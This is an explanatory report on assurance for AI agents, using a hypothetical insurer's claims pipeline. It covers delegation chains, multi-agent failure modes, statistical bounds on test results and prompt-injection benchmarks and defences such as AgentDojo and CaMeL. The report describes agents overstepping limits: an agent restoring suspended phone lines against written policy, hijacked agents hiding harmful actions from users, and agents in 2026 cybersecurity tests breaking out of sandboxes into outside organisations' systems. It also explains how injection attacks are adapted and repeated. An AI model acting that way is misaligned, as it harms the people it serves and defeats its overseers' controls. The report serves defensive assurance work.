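# Assurance for AI agents and multi-agent systems: containment, delegation chains and interaction effects

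## What it means to give assurance about an AI agent

Assurance is the work of building justified confidence in a stated claim about a system. Engineers do this for aircraft and medical devices, and companies that use AI agents must now do it for their agents. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, planning a step, acting through software tools, and observing the result before planning again. An agent can change a database or pay a bill, so its mistakes have effects outside the conversation. Whoever is responsible for those effects needs grounds to believe that the agent will stay within its limits. When several agents pass work to one another, that person also needs grounds to believe that the system as a whole will stay within its limits.

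The model plans, and the tools are the programs and services it can call. The harness is the software between them that runs the loop, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back as text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, treats the loop as the defining feature of an agent. It classes a program that puts a language model through a fixed sequence of steps as a workflow, not an agent. A tester can list a workflow's steps in advance, but an agent picks each step based on the last result and may take different routes on two runs of the same task.

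### A running example: three agents at an insurer

Reid and colleagues distinguish three governance tiers. In the simplest, one organisation controls every agent, as in an internal claims-processing pipeline. In a hypothetical version of such a pipeline, a customer whose kitchen has flooded uploads a form, photographs and a plumber's invoice for $1,400. An intake agent reads these, opens a case and asks a records agent whether the policy covers burst pipes. When the records agent answers, the intake agent asks a payment agent to pay.

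The insurer is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. It has given each agent a boundary, a limit on what the agent may reach or do. The intake agent may read uploaded files and send messages to the other two. The records agent may open only the file of the customer whose case is being handled. The payment agent may pay up to $2,000 per case, to the bank account already on the customer's file.

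A claims manager set these limits but never deals with the payment agent directly. Authority passes from the manager to the intake agent, then to the payment agent, and ends in a bank transfer. This sequence is a delegation chain, and each step in it is a hop. The chain has integrity if, at every hop, someone can verify who authorised the action, for what task and with what limits, and that nobody has widened those limits along the way. Reid and colleagues state the general rule that an agent that creates another should pass on only a subset of its own permissions.

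The plumber's invoice is a weak point because the intake agent has to read it, and whoever wrote it can put anything in it, including text that looks like an instruction. Planting instructions in material an agent reads in order to change what it does is called hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. If this works here, the intake agent becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without authority has tricked into using it on their behalf. The invoice's writer, who cannot ask the payment agent for money directly, could then do so through the intake agent.

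Before exposing real customers to the system, the insurer would run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with made-up customer files and a payment service that moves no money. The insurer hopes for containment, meaning that an agent's effects stay inside a set boundary even when the agent tries to act outside it.

Systems like this one are still unusual. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, report that hardly anyone deliberately connects agents across business functions. The main exception is software development, where coding tools already start several worker agents in parallel.

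### Claim, argument and evidence

Assurance work usually produces an assurance case, which *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines as a structured and auditable collection of arguments, supported by evidence, that a system meets its requirements. For example, the claim might be that the payment agent never pays more than $2,000 on one case. The argument might be that every payment goes through a single payment service, the service rejects any request that would take a case over the limit, and the agent has no other route to the bank. The evidence would be the service's code, the network settings and a log of test requests, some of them deliberately too large. If the agent does have a second route to the bank, the argument fails, and even a thousand successful test requests give little support for the claim because they tested only the payment service.

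"The agent is safe" is too vague to serve as a claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims people make in practice into types, including claims that hold only under stated constraints and claims based on the system's capabilities. A claim of any type has to name the system. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, defines the system being assessed as the model together with its prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, and notes that changing any of them may change how the agent behaves. If an insurer tests its payment agent in March and rewrites the prompt in April, its evidence is about the earlier version of the agent.

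Evidence comes from several activities whose names people often use interchangeably. Evaluation measures whether the system does what it should on a set of tasks. For example, the insurer feeds in 500 old cases and compares the system's payments with what its staff paid. Red-teaming is testing by people or programs that try to make the system fail, for example by submitting doctored invoices. It usually produces an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. This rate is most informative when the attacks are adaptive, meaning that the attackers revise them in response to the defence under test. In an audit, an examiner who did not build the system checks its records and controls against a stated standard. Much of the material is traces, the recorded sequences of an agent's messages and actions. Monitoring means watching the live system. It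 deserves its own name because it is the only one of these activities carried out while the system serves real customers, although Reid and colleagues classify it as evaluation.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute report (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), recommends that an organisation move from simplified simulations to a realistic sandbox, then to a small pilot with extra human oversight, and finally to full deployment with monitoring. Each stage risks a little more harm than the one before and checks whether the earlier stage's apparent findings hold. The report also recommends that red teams be independent of the developers, or at least paid in a way that rewards finding faults, because developers have deadlines to meet.

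For the insurer, assurance comes down to three claims:

1. Each agent stays inside its boundary, including when someone is trying to push it out.
2. Authority survives delegation intact, so that the payment agent never acts on more than the claims manager granted.
3. The group behaves no worse than separate tests of its members predict.

Containment, delegation chains and interaction effects each need their own evidence. An agent can stay within its boundary while acting on a forged request, and agents with excellent individual records can still cause problems when they work together.

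### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Reid and colleagues wrote in a 2025 report that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." This is because each agent's input is partly another agent's output. A tester who examines the payment agent alone has to choose the requests it receives, and will probably choose sensible ones. In the real system, the requests come from an intake agent that may have misread an invoice.

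They describe six ways a group of agents can fail even when one organisation runs all of them and nobody is attacking. In a cascade, one agent makes an error and the next agent relies on it. In their example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units"; the purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books lorries and warehouses. Every agent after the first does its own job correctly. Communication failures can happen without any error. For example, a grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning fragile but no longer collapsing, and a public relations agent tells the whole district to switch everything back on.

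Monoculture is the failure that most directly undermines separate testing. Suppose five fraud-checking agents each miss 10% of frauds. If their misses were independent, all five would miss the same fraud only once in 100,000 cases. If they all run on the same language model and share its blind spots, they could all miss the same fraud in as many as one in ten cases, and testing each agent separately would give the same results either way. Conformity bias is a related failure, in which agents talk each other into a shared mistake. The last two failure modes on the list are poor models of what other agents know, and mixed motives. In the report's hypothetical example of mixed motives, a stock-keeping agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999 because a cash-management agent requires approval for anything above $10,000.

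These examples are hypothetical. The report offers them as guidance on where to look and doesn't estimate how often real groups fail this way. It also notes that groups sometimes do better than their members, for instance when several agents vote and individual errors cancel out. An interaction effect is any difference, whether better or worse, between how agents behave together and what their separate behaviour would predict. If the insurer's three agents fail on 1%, 2% and 1% of cases when tested alone, and failures are independent, at least one agent should fail on about 4% of cases. A measured rate of either 12% or 1% would be an interaction effect.

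Software engineers knew about this problem long before language models. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces it to work on architectural mismatch in the 1990s and on "feature interaction", where components that each pass their own tests misbehave in combination. There are now proofs for agents too. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) considers a forbidden result that needs two capabilities at once. Suppose the insurer lets the records agent update the bank account on a customer's file, while the payment agent pays whatever account the file shows. Neither agent alone can send money to a stranger, but together they can. The paper calls its counterexample intentionally minimal. Bookkeepers guard against the same kind of combination when they keep the person who registers suppliers separate from the person who pays them.

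*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves the stronger result that no list of approved agents can identify exactly which pairs are safe together. The paper constructs two families of agents, α and β. Every agent is safe when it runs alone, and a pair (αᵢ, βⱼ) is unsafe exactly when i = j. Suppose there were a list such that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on it. The pairs (α₁, β₂) and (α₂, β₁) are safe, so all four agents must be on the list. But then α₁ and β₁ are both on the list, and they are unsafe together. The proof does not rule out an over-cautious list that rejects some safe pairs. Neither paper gives a rate at which real groups of agents become unsafe, but they do show that testing each agent is not enough to conclude that the system is safe without a further argument about how the agents combine.

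### Telling an agent not to act, and preventing the act

The insurer can impose the $2,000 limit by writing it into the payment agent's instructions, or by having the payment service reject any larger request, whatever the agent has decided. People call both a boundary, but they support very different claims.

Huang measured the gap using 456 recorded runs of τ²-bench, a public test in which one model plays a support agent for a phone company and another plays the customer. The written policy forbade the agent from restoring a suspended line after a record had shown that the contract had ended. The agent received such a record in 32 runs and restored the line anyway in 30 of them. The benchmark's scoring passed 22 of those 30 because it checked the outcome and not the steps the agent took. Huang then replayed the 30 restoration calls through a gate, software that checks each call before executing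 it, and the gate refused all of them.

The figure of 30 out of 32 should not be generalized to other agents or rules. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that newer ones have long since surpassed. The same agent followed other written rules without exception, identifying the customer before changing an account in all 302 runs where that rule applied. An instruction may therefore work well or hardly at all, and only testing that rule on that agent can show which. The replay also did not let the agent continue after a refusal, so there is no evidence about what it would have tried next.

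A gate works only if every relevant call passes through it and the information it checks is still current when the call executes. That information must also be correct. If the phone company's database wrongly lists a contract as live, the gate will let the call through. Because a gate can only allow or refuse calls, it can block a payment until the records agent has checked the policy, but it cannot make the payment agent notify the customer afterwards.

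Huang therefore distinguishes claims by strength. An exact claim covers every possible run, under stated assumptions. A suite claim covers only a named set of test runs. A risk claim sets an upper limit on the probability of a violation for a named distribution of tasks. The gate supports an exact claim about the phone company's system with the gate installed, but no claim about the same agent without it. When no software enforces a limit, the strongest claim available is usually a suite or risk claim, which requires counting test runs.

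### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the insurer's red team makes n attempts to hijack the intake agent and every one fails. If the true success rate of such attempts is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest success rate that the record leaves reasonably open:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

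This is the one-sided 95% upper bound, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robotics, gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50, since smaller tests like these are common in practice. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on networks, uses the rule in reverse to plan its experiments, and finds that it needs a few hundred runs for each combination of conditions to assert a damage rate below 1%. Readers can't calculate the bound from a report of "0% attack success" unless it also gives the number of attempts.

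In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor, to allow for the ways in which simulation makes the system look more reliable than it is. By the same arithmetic, this doesn't work when the simulation shows no failures, because the product is zero however large the factor. It makes more sense to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate.

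An attacker, moreover, does not have to stop at one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 2% and k = 50 that is about 64%. Putting the two formulas together shows how much a clean record leaves open against a persistent attacker:

| Clean trials | Upper bound for one attempt | The same bound carried to 50 attempts |
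|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% |

The percentages in the table are upper bounds based on the test record, and the true rates may be far lower. To bring the upper bound for the whole series of attempts down to 5%, the tester needs about 58 clean trials for every attempt the attacker may make. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed than the formula predicts, because p rises as the attempts go on.

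Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, extend this reasoning to dangerous tasks with several stages, where testers often start the agent at each stage separately. They point out that a clean record is evidence about single attempts, while the risk in deployment comes from a campaign of many. How fast the risk grows depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. For a task with four stages and ten clean trials at each, the record supports a completion risk of at most 1% (at 97.5% confidence) for a campaign of up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that limit for only 10 attempts.

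Both basic formulas assume independent trials, and agent tests often break that assumption. Huang's 456 runs consisted of 114 tasks run four times each, and one rule was never violated in any of them. The upper bound on that rule's violation rate is 0.66% if all 456 runs are treated as independent, but 2.6% if only the 114 tasks are. Huang calls the lower figure optimistic. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) adds that correlated actions within an episode do not count as extra trials, and that a claim must specify the tasks and conditions its evidence covers. Runs that can exchange messages also do not count as separate trials.

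A hidden common cause can make risk estimates that assume independent attempts too low or too high. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues imagine a campaign in which an unseen factor, present with probability r, makes every attempt succeed, and its absence makes every attempt fail. If r is 2%, each attempt viewed alone has a 2% chance of success. A task with two stages then also succeeds 2% of the time, fifty times more often than the 0.04% that independence predicts. But fifty tries at a single stage also have only a 2% chance of producing a success, whereas assuming independence would give 64%, because every try has the same outcome as the first.

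Someone has to decide what counts as one trial before using either formula. For the insurer, a trial is probably a whole case, not a message or a payment. If its 300 clean test cases are variations on 20 invoice templates, the cautious value of n is 20, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 13.9%.

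## Testing whether one agent can be hijacked by what it reads

The insurer's first claim, that each agent stays inside its boundary even under attack, depends on how the intake agent handles the invoices it reads. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is processing as one stream of text, with no formal separation between them. A sentence in a plumber's invoice can therefore affect the model as if the insurer had written it. A hijacking test measures how often that happens.

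### How the test works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set out the design that much later testing builds on. The tester creates a simulated environment, such as a bank with accounts, bills and payment tools, and fills it with invented data. The tester then writes a user task, an ordinary request such as paying a bill stored in a file, and an injection task, what the attacker wants, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. The tester puts text promoting the injection task somewhere that an outsider could plausibly control and that the agent has to read, in this case the bill. After the agent runs, a short program compares the environment before and after to check whether the agent paid the bill and whether any money went to the attacker.

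The forbidden outcome therefore must be something a program can check. Some benchmarks ask a language model to judge the run instead, which takes less work to set up. Debenedetti and colleagues rejected that approach because planted text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

AgentDojo keeps usefulness and security apart by reporting three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
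- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the attack success rate across all attacked cases.

An agent that refused to open any file would have an attack success rate of zero, and only its benign utility would show that it was useless. Utility under attack is low for an agent that drops the whole job whenever a document looks suspicious. An attacker could stop such an agent from processing the insurer's claims without controlling a payment.

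The first version had 97 user tasks spread over an office workspace, a Slack messaging system, a travel agency and a bank. The tester pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, which gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases. By 2026 the benchmark had grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). That paper also describes a control in which the tester gives the agent the injection task as if the user had asked for it. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure to do it under attack isn't evidence that it resists injection.

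A low attack success rate can mean that the agent is robust, that it is too incompetent to carry out the attack, or that the attack was poorly written. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, and suggested that weaker models often accepted the planted instruction but failed to carry it out. Averages also hid large differences between tasks. Against an agent running on GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, while one travel task that required two unrelated harmful actions never succeeded. Wording mattered too, as one attack worked in 45.8% of cases but in only 23.2% when it guessed the user's name wrong.

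Faults in the test can also distort the scores. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that in some AgentDojo cases the planted text replaces information that the user task needs, such as the details of the bill to be paid. No agent could complete those tasks, so measured utility under attack is lower than it should be.

### Attacks written for the model being tested

The clearest early evidence that the choice of attack can determine a test's result came from the US government. In January 2025, staff at what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran AgentDojo on an agent built on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

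CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to write attacks for this model. The teams developed the attacks on a random subset of the office-workspace tasks and tested them on the remaining tasks, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The agent was the same in both measurements, so the earlier 11% was low mostly because those attacks were old. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of the target system.

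CAISI also found that repeating attacks made them more likely to succeed. Across five injection tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts.

If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the repeated-attempts formula would put success within 25 tries at almost 100%. The measured rate was lower, which implies that the chances varied widely between cases. Even at a 10% chance per attempt, an attack should succeed within 25 tries about 93% of the time, so there must have been a sizeable group of cases in which attacks almost never succeeded. CAISI recommends reporting each injection task separately because the tasks differ so much in the harm they do. An insurer would care far more about a 5% success rate for redirecting payments than about a 90% rate for sending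 a harmless email.

Newer models have replaced the one CAISI tested, so the 81% result doesn't describe any agent a company would choose today. The two methods, writing attacks for the target and repeating them, are now normal practice.

### The public competitions

A few government red-teamers can try only a limited number of ideas. Gray Swan, a company that runs a public platform for attacking AI models, has used prize money to recruit many more people. It ran two large competitions on agents with support from UK AISI and several AI developers.

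*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, for prizes totalling $171,800. More than 62,000 succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour. Instructions planted in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

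The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. One attack per behaviour produced violations on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attacks per behaviour produced violations on close to 100% of behaviours for most models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the later competition, in which all the attacks were indirect. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

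The 27.1% and 8.5% rates aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 paper counts successes per user session and the later one counts successes per attempt. Dividing successes by attempts in both cases gives 3.4% for the first competition and 3.2% for the second. Even these figures don't establish whether agents became safer over the year, because the first includes direct attacks and the models, scenarios and rules for success had all changed.

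One of the new rules was that most attacks had to stay hidden. The agent had to perform the harmful action and then give the user a final answer with no sign that anything had gone wrong. This matters because many users read only the final answer, but it also lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives the published 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 hid about 24% of its harmful actions, and dividing its published rate by that share implies that it acted on the attacker's instruction in roughly 2% of attempts. The 16% and 2% figures are more relevant to the insurer, which loses the money whether or not the agent's report looks normal.

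Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Someone writing a fraudulent invoice would know neither, which is a good reason to expect lower rates from ordinary criminals. But the bound applies only to attacks that fit the competition's format. It excludes attackers who can follow up after seeing the agent's response, and it doesn't count actions that the agent went on to reveal.

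Successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Claude Opus 4.5 withstood about 99.5% of some 12,000 attempts, but participants found a successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

Attacks also transferred unevenly between models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, those that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Those that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. A company that tests a strong model with attacks collected from a weak one is therefore likely to see few attacks succeed, even if the strong model is vulnerable to others.

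A buyer also cannot infer robustness from a general capability ranking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary of the same data, notes that more capable models were not uniformly more robust. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was −0.31, which with 13 models is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A model's family and training seem to matter more than its general capability.

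### Why fixed attacks make defences look good

Developers have responded with many defences, and most of their papers report attack success rates close to zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that these results mostly reflect weak testing. Attackers can study a defence once it is published or deployed and choose a method to suit it, so a defence should be tested against the strongest attacker who knows how it works. Most papers instead use a fixed list of old attacks, or a general-purpose attack program that nobody has adapted to the defence.

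They tested this argument on 12 published defences of four kinds. Some add wording to the prompt that marks trusted text or repeats the user's request. Some train the model on examples of attacks, and others place a separate detector in front of it. The rest run a check whose details the attacker supposedly doesn't know. The team attacked each defence with a program that repeatedly generated a text and used the system's response to generate a better one.

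Two defences that rely on prompt wording let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist planted instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%. One of the hidden-check defences failed 76% of the time against an attack designed without knowledge of it, and 95% against an attacker who knew its details.

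The team also held an online contest with more than 500 human attackers, who collectively broke every scenario in a selected set. The automated search broke 69% of that set.

A defender could object that this attacker is unrealistically strong. Nasr and colleagues gave themselves ample computing power, full knowledge of each design and, when attacking detectors, the detector's confidence score after every try. They reply that security engineers have long assumed an attacker who knows the design, and that a defence that fails after a day on rented processors is no real barrier. Their reply seems right for any claim that a defence prevents hijacking. It is less decisive for the insurer's everyday risk, where many fraudsters may send one crude invoice and move on. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

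A rate of 95% here means that a long search eventually found a working attack for 95% of the cases. It can't be compared with the rates from the competitions, because it isn't the share of attempts that succeeded.

A later experiment shows that a large collection of successful attacks can be less varied than it looks. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two automated attack tools on the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on. At worst, the attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 difficult cases against the copy trained on the larger collection, and in 11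 against the other copy.

Forty cases is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four versions of the experiment. The researchers attribute the pattern to attack tools' tendency to find one successful trick and reword it thousands of times. If so, a system "tested against thousands of attacks" may have been tested against only a handful of distinct ones. The insurer's invoice templates raise the same problem of deciding what counts as one trial.

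The team's own defence, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against it less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult cases. PIPETTE seems to be an improvement, but its score also depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

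### Hijacking rates in 2026

Recent models resist planted instructions much better than the ones CAISI tested. Most of the public figures come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. On Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect attacks, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark resisted best, with attackers succeeding 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

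The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a web browser. OpenAI's August update to its GPT-5.6 card, described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, gives an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on the Sol version. VentureBeat reported figures for two slightly older models, first from Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6 and later from the card for Opus 4.8.

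| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | up to 15 | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark, Gray Swan benchmark | up to 15 | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | up to 15 | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect tests | average per attempt, total not given | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
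| Claude Opus 5, web browser | 129 scenarios, attempts in each not given | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | up to 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |

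The setting matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, attackers given 200 tries succeeded more than half the time. The newer Opus 4.8 has a higher attack success rate for coding than Opus 4.6, but this doesn't show that it is weaker, because its figure comes from an adaptive attack tool and the two tests may differ in other ways. An insurer whose agent reads invoices would need a figure for agents that read uploaded documents, ideally the insurer's own, rather than a figure for coding.

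Success rates also depend on how strong the test's attacks are. In the public competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, counting every participant's failed ideas. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7% for the same model on a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% rate would rise to 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. As in CAISI's experiment, repetition helps the attacker a great deal but less than independence would predict, presumably because some cases resist every attack in the set.

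The 0% attack success rate for Opus 5 in the browser is a strong result. VentureBeat's headline figure for Opus 4.8 in a browser was 31% before safeguards. But if each of the 129 scenarios counts as one independent trial, the true rate for Opus 5 could still be as high as 2.3% (the rule of three, at 95% confidence), and that bound applies only to attacks like those in the test.

There is less evidence from outside the companies. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Opus 4.6, and make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this would imply a success rate below 0.05%. However, they all had the same target and goal, and the assistant's instructions specifically prohibited what the attackers were asking for. The challenge is good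 evidence about that assistant and that secret, but it doesn't contradict the 78.6% for the same model on a graphical interface.

These results suggest that crude attacks on the best models now mostly fail, but that a persistent, skilled attacker still has a fair chance of succeeding in some settings. No developer has published an attack success rate that an insurer could apply directly to its own system.

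### CaMeL: a plan that the attacker cannot rewrite

All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke depend on a model recognising or ignoring a planted instruction. Another approach is to design the system so that a fooled model can do less harm. AgentDojo included a simple version in 2024. Before reading anything from outside, the agent had to choose the tools it needed for the user's request, and it lost access to the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, could read them but not send any. This cut attack success to 7.5%. It couldn't help in the 17% of cases where the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attacker's, and it didn't suit tasks where the agent needs the result from one tool to choose the next.

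CaMeL, which Debenedetti and another group of colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), develops this idea much further. In the insurer's case it would work as follows:

1. A planning model sees the claims manager's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the invoice. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, for example: read the invoice, extract the amount, look up the customer's bank account, pay.
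2. When the program needs something from the invoice, it passes the text to a second model that has no access to tools. This quarantined model returns a value, such as $1,400, and the program stores it in a variable.
3. The software that runs the program labels every value with its origin and carries the label over to anything computed from that value.
4. Before each tool call, the same software checks the labels against written policies. One policy might be that the account number in a payment must come from the customer's file.

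*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) stresses that this approach treats the model as a black box. The checks are ordinary software and work the same way however persuasive the planted text is. If the invoice contains an order to send the customer's file to a stranger, the order doesn't change the plan, because the program has no such step. If the planted text fools the quarantined model into returning the attacker's account number, the software blocks the payment because the label shows where the number came from.

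In Huang's terms, this is an exact claim because it covers every possible invoice, whereas the attack success rates above are suite claims about particular sets of attacks. It rests on assumptions that someone has to check: the request really comes from the claims manager, the labels are right, the policies cover every dangerous flow of data, and the software that runs the plan has no faults. *Operationalizing CaMeL* regards Python as a weakness on the last point, because features such as flexible data types make it hard to prove in advance where information can go. It recommends a smaller, purpose-built language. The policies also check only individual tool calls, so limits on a whole sequence of actions need an additional mechanism.

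One drawback of CaMeL is the preparation it requires. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output by looking at it, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles the output before anyone has seen it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the method to several agents, reports that the standard tool descriptions in both of its benchmarks didn't specify the output's structure, and that agents completed too few tasks to be useful without this information. Adding it is a modest job that a company does once for each set of tools.

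The drop in completed tasks can be larger. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, on AgentDojo tasks. Across nine combinations of model and defence, agents completed between 26.3% and 66.7% of tasks when nobody was attacking, and attacks succeeded between 0.0% and 6.4% of the time. Without a defence, one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed 63.2% of tasks, and fixed attacks on it succeeded 50.4% of the time. These defences clearly reduce successful attacks, but they leave agents built on some models failing most of their ordinary tasks.

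CaMeL is weakest at protecting the accuracy of the data. Debenedetti and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that isolating the planner would not help if the planted text aimed only to change a result, for instance by getting a particular hotel recommended. In the insurer's case, an invoice could lead the quarantined model to read $1,400 as $1,900. The plan would still run exactly as written, but it would pay the right customer the wrong amount.

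*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured this weakness with attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against agents with no defence. Separating the planner from the untrusted text reduced the success rate to 25.0% without any data-flow policies and to 23.1% with CaMeL's normal policies.

A strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, brought the rate to zero. Influence is indirect when untrusted data affects whether an action happens without supplying any value to it. Suppose the insurer's plan is to pay at once if the invoice is marked overdue and otherwise to wait for a human. Whoever wrote the invoice then decides whether a human looks at it, but normal tracking misses this because the payment call contains nothing from the invoice.

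The zero depends on policies that separate every harmful flow from the legitimate ones, and the paper warns that a complete set is much harder to write for a real system than for a benchmark. It would be especially hard for the insurer, because invoices are supposed to influence its payments. Blocking that influence would stop every claim, but a policy that let an invoice set the amount would also let through a false amount, up to whatever limit the payment service enforces.

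## Test environments that were open to the internet, 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and a government institute reported that agents had gone outside their boundaries while working on tasks their own testers had set. Unlike in a hijacking test, no attacker had to plant text for the agents to read. This matters for assurance because testers rely on a sandbox to watch dangerous behaviour without anyone getting hurt. If the insurer's sandbox were connected to the real bank, a failed test would pay out real money.

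### Anthropic's three incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this review, which covered 141,006 past runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

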